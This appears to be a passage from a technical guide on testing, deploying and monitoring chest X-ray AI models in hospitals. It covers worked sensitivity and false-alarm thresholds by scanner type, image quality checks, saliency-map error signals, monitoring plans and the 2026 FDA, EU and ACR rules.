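The choice of method depends on how much of the model the tester can see and how many images someone can label. Where errors do harm, a label-free method should never be the only evidence for using a model, but it can justify delaying its use. A hospital that can label even 50 to 100 images should do that first.

| What the tester has | What to do | How to read the result |
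|---|---|---|
| Answers from one model, no labels | Don't estimate accuracy | Consistent answers may be consistently wrong |
| Answers from several models, no labels | Calculate how often they disagree, and have experts review those images first | Disagreement sets a minimum for the errors; agreement sets no maximum |
| A score for each image and labelled source images | Calculate ATC, separately for each class if possible | A large fall is a reason to collect labels; a steady value is not reassuring |
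| Access to the features | Check direction consistency | Useful mainly when the classes form clear clusters |
| Many classifiers trained on the same source data | Plot their agreement at both sites | Use the line only if the points lie close to it |
| Labelled source images and software that can imitate the new site | Test the model on the edited images | Covers only the differences that the software imitates |
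| 25 to 200 local labels | Estimate a rate for each finding and answer, from local counts or with a weak prior | Treat 95% intervals as too narrow, especially at an unusual site |
| Several hundred local labels for each important finding | Use the local counts alone | The prior no longer matters much |

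## Deciding on deployment and watching for failure afterwards

A hospital can't decide whether to use a model from an accuracy estimate alone, because the same error rate can be tolerable in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose the group of three hospitals has finished its test for collapsed lungs, with 100 positive and 350 normal X-rays from each type of machine, and scales the results up to a year's work. It counts images that got no answer as not flagged.

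| Machine | Collapsed lungs flagged | 95% interval | Normal images flagged | Missed per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A, fixed | 92% | 85–96% | 4% | 16 | 792 |
| Maker A, portable | 84% | 76–90% | 8% | 6 | 77 |
| Maker B, fixed | 90% | 83–94% | 6% | 10 | 594 |
| Maker B, portable | 68% | 58–76% | 12% | 102 | 922 |

Over the year, the model would flag about 525 of 660 collapsed lungs, or 80%, and raise about 2,385 false alarms.

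### Setting the tolerable error

Because radiologists would read flagged X-rays first, a miss costs a patient time, and how much time depends on what happens to the unflagged images. Suppose every X-ray now waits 60 minutes and a flagged one would wait 10. If s is the sensitivity and u is the new wait for unflagged images, a patient with a collapsed lung waits on average 10s + u(1 − s) minutes. The model shortens that wait only if

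s > (u − 60) / (u − 10).

| Wait for unflagged images | Sensitivity needed | Machines whose whole interval is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 17% | All four types |
| 4 hours | 78% | Fixed units of both makers |
| 12 hours | 93% | None |

With the four-hour wait, the overall sensitivity of 80% would pass. But on maker B's portable units, the average wait for a collapsed lung would rise from 60 minutes to 84, and about 102 patients a year would wait four hours. The group should use the model on the fixed units only, keep reading maker B's portable images in the usual order, and collect more cases from maker A's portable units, where the result is too uncertain. This restriction makes the model safer, but it leaves out 360 of the 660 cases and so removes more than half of the possible benefit.

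If radiologists still read every X-ray within 70 minutes, the group can use the model on all four types of machine. It should reject the 12-hour plan. It also shouldn't let the model clear X-rays without a radiologist reading them, because about 135 collapsed lungs a year would then go unreported.

The formula overrates the model because it treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, when a collapsed lung can kill a patient during one long wait. The group should therefore set a maximum wait for unflagged images. It should also check that radiologists read those images as carefully as before, since a missing flag may reassure them.

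False alarms need a separate limit. If the group considers one early reading worth up to k false alarms, at least 1 in k + 1 flags must be right. For k = 10, that is 9%. All four types of machine pass, with the lowest share, 13%, on maker B's fixed units. Maker B's portable units have twice the false-alarm rate of its fixed units, yet 19% of their flags are right because collapsed lungs are more common among the patients they image. With k = 5, the required share would be 17% and maker B's fixed units would fail.

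A smaller test can expose a very poor model but can't establish much more. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* describes a 2020 trial in Moscow whose organisers used two sets of 100 chest X-rays to check that programs met a minimum standard before they handled live images. If half of such a set showed disease and a program caught 45 of the 50 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

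The group should then run the model silently on live images for a few weeks, with no effect on care. A test on archived files can miss faults in the live connection, such as images that reach the model before they are correctly converted. The silent run also tests the rule that decides which images the model may read. That rule may depend on file headers, which can be incomplete or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that one header field gave the view in only 56.5% of files. In 2.9% of those files, the field would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

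### Checks on image quality

The tools in that pipeline, called AutoQC, check X-rays for faults before anyone uses the images. The developers built and tested AutoQC with images from 39 centres in seven countries. Its quality score caught 34.0% of poor images and passed 96.7% of acceptable ones. It mostly missed scratches and missing pixels. When the developers left out images with those faults, it caught all the remaining poor ones, including blurred, low-contrast and oversharpened images.

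Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays are poor. At the published rates, the score would reject 17 of them, let 33 through and also reject 31 acceptable images. The balance between poor images caught and acceptable images rejected would be better at a hospital where scratches are rare, so each hospital needs to measure it on its own images.

Another AutoQC tool paints over text and markers, which could remove some shortcuts. In about 0.5% of X-rays, it also painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. With 39,000 X-rays a year, the hospital group could expect about 180 such images, and the paint might hide the edge of a collapsed lung. The developers made AutoQC to clean up research collections, where losing an image matters little. In live use, each rejected image should go straight to a radiologist, so that patients don't face the delays that rejected photographs caused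 in the Thai eye clinics.

A model can misread a sharp, well-exposed image because of how the machine processed it. **Detectors of unfamiliar input** try to catch such cases by comparing the features of a new image with those of earlier ones. However, they measure how different an image is rather than whether the model will misread it. The encoder 3DINO, for example, produced different features for different brain MRI datasets but still did well on new ones. A detector built on an encoder like this might reject many images that the encoder could read. Users of a closed model would also have to get the features from a substitute encoder.

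### Abstention and warnings on single cases

A hospital can also discard answers that seem doubtful. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared two ways of finding them. They trained two classifiers of different designs on chest X-rays from the NIH, then tested each on 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray, at the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong.

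The simplest signal was confidence, measured by how far a score lay above the threshold. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive calls lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. In Hanoi, that share fell from 56.6% to 42.1% for one classifier, a convolutional network. But by the published counts, abstaining on the other half would also have discarded about 168 of the network's 504 correct positive calls.

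The other signal was a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to the score. Many products show one beside each answer so that a reader can notice when the model relied on the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues measured how plausible each map was by its enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating the convolutional network's correct positive calls from its wrong ones. The last column shows the result of adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector fitted at the NIH.

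| Site | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The results rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site for either classifier. The heatmaps did carry some information in Hanoi, but the detector used it in the wrong direction. Among NIH calls of equal confidence, those with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it went with correct calls. Refitting the detector on local labels helped somewhat with missed findings at the new sites but didn't improve detection of false alarms.

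The design of the convolutional network explains part of this. The values in its full heatmap add up to the score, apart from a constant, so the map mostly rearranges evidence already in the score. The strong evidence behind a false alarm also usually lies in the chest.

The study tested ordinary classifiers, summarised each heatmap by a single number and did not ask radiologists to use the heatmaps. Its results are still a good reason not to count a plausible heatmap as a safeguard. GPT, Gemini and Claude can give written explanations instead, and Chapagai and colleagues say that these explanations need the same test across hospitals. Until such tests exist, a hospital has no good reason to trust an answer more because its explanation sounds right.

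Local labels were more useful for resetting the decision threshold. With thresholds set at the NIH, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUROC stayed above 0.82. A new threshold could recover much of that loss, but warnings on positive predictions could not, because the network made almost none.

### What monitoring can miss

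After deployment, the hospital has to watch for changes in the images, the patients and the model, and no single measure covers all three.

| What to track, for each device | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device, software version, image size and brightness | A new machine or a fault in file conversion | Whether the change affects the answers |
| Share of images flagged and share unanswered | A jump in false alarms or refusals | Missed cases of a rare disease; changes that cancel out |
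| A labelled sample of new cases | A fall in sensitivity or specificity | A fall that is small or recent |
| A fixed set of stored images, sent to the model every week | A change in the model, prompt or conversion | A change in the scanner or the patients |

The share of images the model flags takes little effort to track, but it is easy to misread because it mainly reflects specificity. Collapsed lungs are so rare that nearly all flags are false alarms. Maker B's fixed units take 10,000 X-rays a year, of which the model flags about 13 a week. If the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the weekly number would fall by less than one, and even a full year of counts might not show the drop. If its false alarms doubled, the number would rise to about 25 a week, which staff could notice within two weeks.

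Detecting misses requires labelled cases. Suppose the group reviews each type of machine after every 50 new cases of collapsed lung, and investigates if the model missed 10 or more. If the true sensitivity is 90%, about 2% of reviews would trigger an investigation by chance. At a sensitivity of 80%, 56% of reviews would trigger one, and at 70%, 96% would. Maker B's portable units supply 50 cases in about eight weeks and its fixed units in six months, but maker A's portable units take 15 months. The group could pool cases from maker A's portable units with those from similar machines if it has checked that the model performs similarly on them.

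Radiologists read every image, so their reports can supply most of the labels. But the model's flags may influence those reports, so some radiologists should read a random sample without seeing the model's answers. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged images, it would lose the labels for those images and could no longer count the model's misses.

### When to repeat the test

The hospital knows about some changes in advance and shouldn't wait for monitoring to reveal their effects.

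| Change | What to run before relying on the model again |
|---|---|
| New scanner or scanner software | Silent use on new images, then a comparison with the old device or version |
| New model version | The old and new versions on the same stored images |
| New prompt or example images | The old and new prompts on the same stored images, plus the image-swap check |
| New conversion or resizing software | Both routes from the same original files |
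| New ward or group of patients | A labelled local sample |

A hospital can quickly test a new model or prompt on stored images, but it can't use them to test a new scanner, because that scanner didn't produce them. It can test a new way of converting the images only if it has kept the original files as well as the converted ones.

The provider can also change the model's version, as happened during the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. The hospital should ask for a fixed version, record which version gave each answer, and find out how much notice the provider will give before withdrawing that version. It should also write down in advance which result will stop the model's use and who can switch it off, and keep these rules simple enough to apply at night.

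### Systems that act without a human reader

A radiologist can correct a model's answer before anyone acts on it, but a car that steers by its cameras leaves no time for that check. At 100 km/h it travels 28 metres in a second, so the model can safely give no answer only if the car has a safe fallback, such as slowing down. The test must include that fallback, because a car that brakes hard whenever the sun is low is also dangerous.

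The error rate per image is a poor measure of safety here. At 30 images a second, an error in one image in a million would occur about every nine hours. Most of these errors might do no harm because the next image corrects them, but a dirty lens or a new camera setting can spoil thousands of images in a row. A second camera of the same type may fail in the same conditions, so a different sensor, such as radar, is a better check.

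The tolerable rate of serious failure is also far lower, so it is hard to prove that a system meets it. By the rule of 3/n, ruling out more than one serious failure per million kilometres takes about three million kilometres without a serious failure. If the camera or model changes, there is less reason to count the kilometres driven before the change. Developers therefore also need simulated and staged tests of rare events.

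### Binding rules in December 2026

In the United States, companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for diagnosing disease. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. No GPT, Gemini or Claude model was therefore authorised to read X-rays at that time.

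Another option for the hospital group may be an FDA-cleared program that detects collapsed lungs, among other findings (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes it as computer-aided detection built on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Clearance covers a stated use but does not establish how the program performs on maker B's portable units, so the local test is still worth running.

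Some report-writing tools have the FDA's "breakthrough" status, including one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status gives a developer closer contact with the FDA during review, but it is not permission to sell the product.

In the European Union, the medical device rules already apply to diagnostic software. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed these, adopting the final text on 29 June 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For AI in medical devices, the high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 (Taylor Wessing, *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawmakers rejected industry groups' request for a single set of requirements under the device rules, so most AI medical devices will have to satisfy both laws (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and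 IVDs confirmed as high-risk*).

These laws apply mainly to whoever puts a product on the market for a medical purpose. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model may take on some of a manufacturer's duties, and should get legal advice before using the tool on patients.

### Guidance, proposals and developers' terms

FDA guidance explains the agency's approach but is not legally binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a final guidance document under which a manufacturer can agree a plan of future changes with the FDA and then make those changes without a new application for each. An authorised product can therefore change after a hospital has tested it, so the hospital should ask for the plan and for notice of each update.

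In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life (summarised in Morrison Foerster, 2025). The agency put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance plans for fiscal 2026.

For generative AI, the FDA has released only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), which asks for comments and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its main ideas. The evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would test a product on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for example by running it silently on real patients. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return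 for closer monitoring afterwards. This would make local monitoring more important, because some failures would first appear in hospitals.

People disagree about who should do that work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is reasonable for the model itself, but a maker cannot easily test every hospital's mix of machines, software and patients, so each hospital would still need a local test even if the maker were clearly responsible.

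The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* tells radiology practices to set up an AI oversight group, keep a list of tools and their versions, test each tool locally before use, and monitor it afterwards. A version of the text on the ACR document site recommends agreeing on measures of acceptable performance before the evaluation, and extra oversight for tools outside FDA regulation, including vision-language models. It also states that the parameter does not set a legal standard of care.

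The ACR's ARCH-AI programme also recognises facilities that follow these practices. According to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*, the recognition goes to organisations that attest to having the right procedures in place. It is not evidence that a particular model works on a hospital's scanners.

A provider's contract can be stricter than the law. Before sending any patient's image, the hospital should read the terms and the system card for the exact version it plans to use. The system card is the developer's description of a model's tests and limits. The hospital should check whether the terms allow diagnostic use, require a clinician to review each answer, or let the provider keep the images or train on them. If the provider trains on the hospital's private test set, that set will no longer be a fair test of the next version. Good results on medical images in a system card can help the hospital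 choose candidate models, but they can't replace any row of the group's own table unless the card breaks them down by device.
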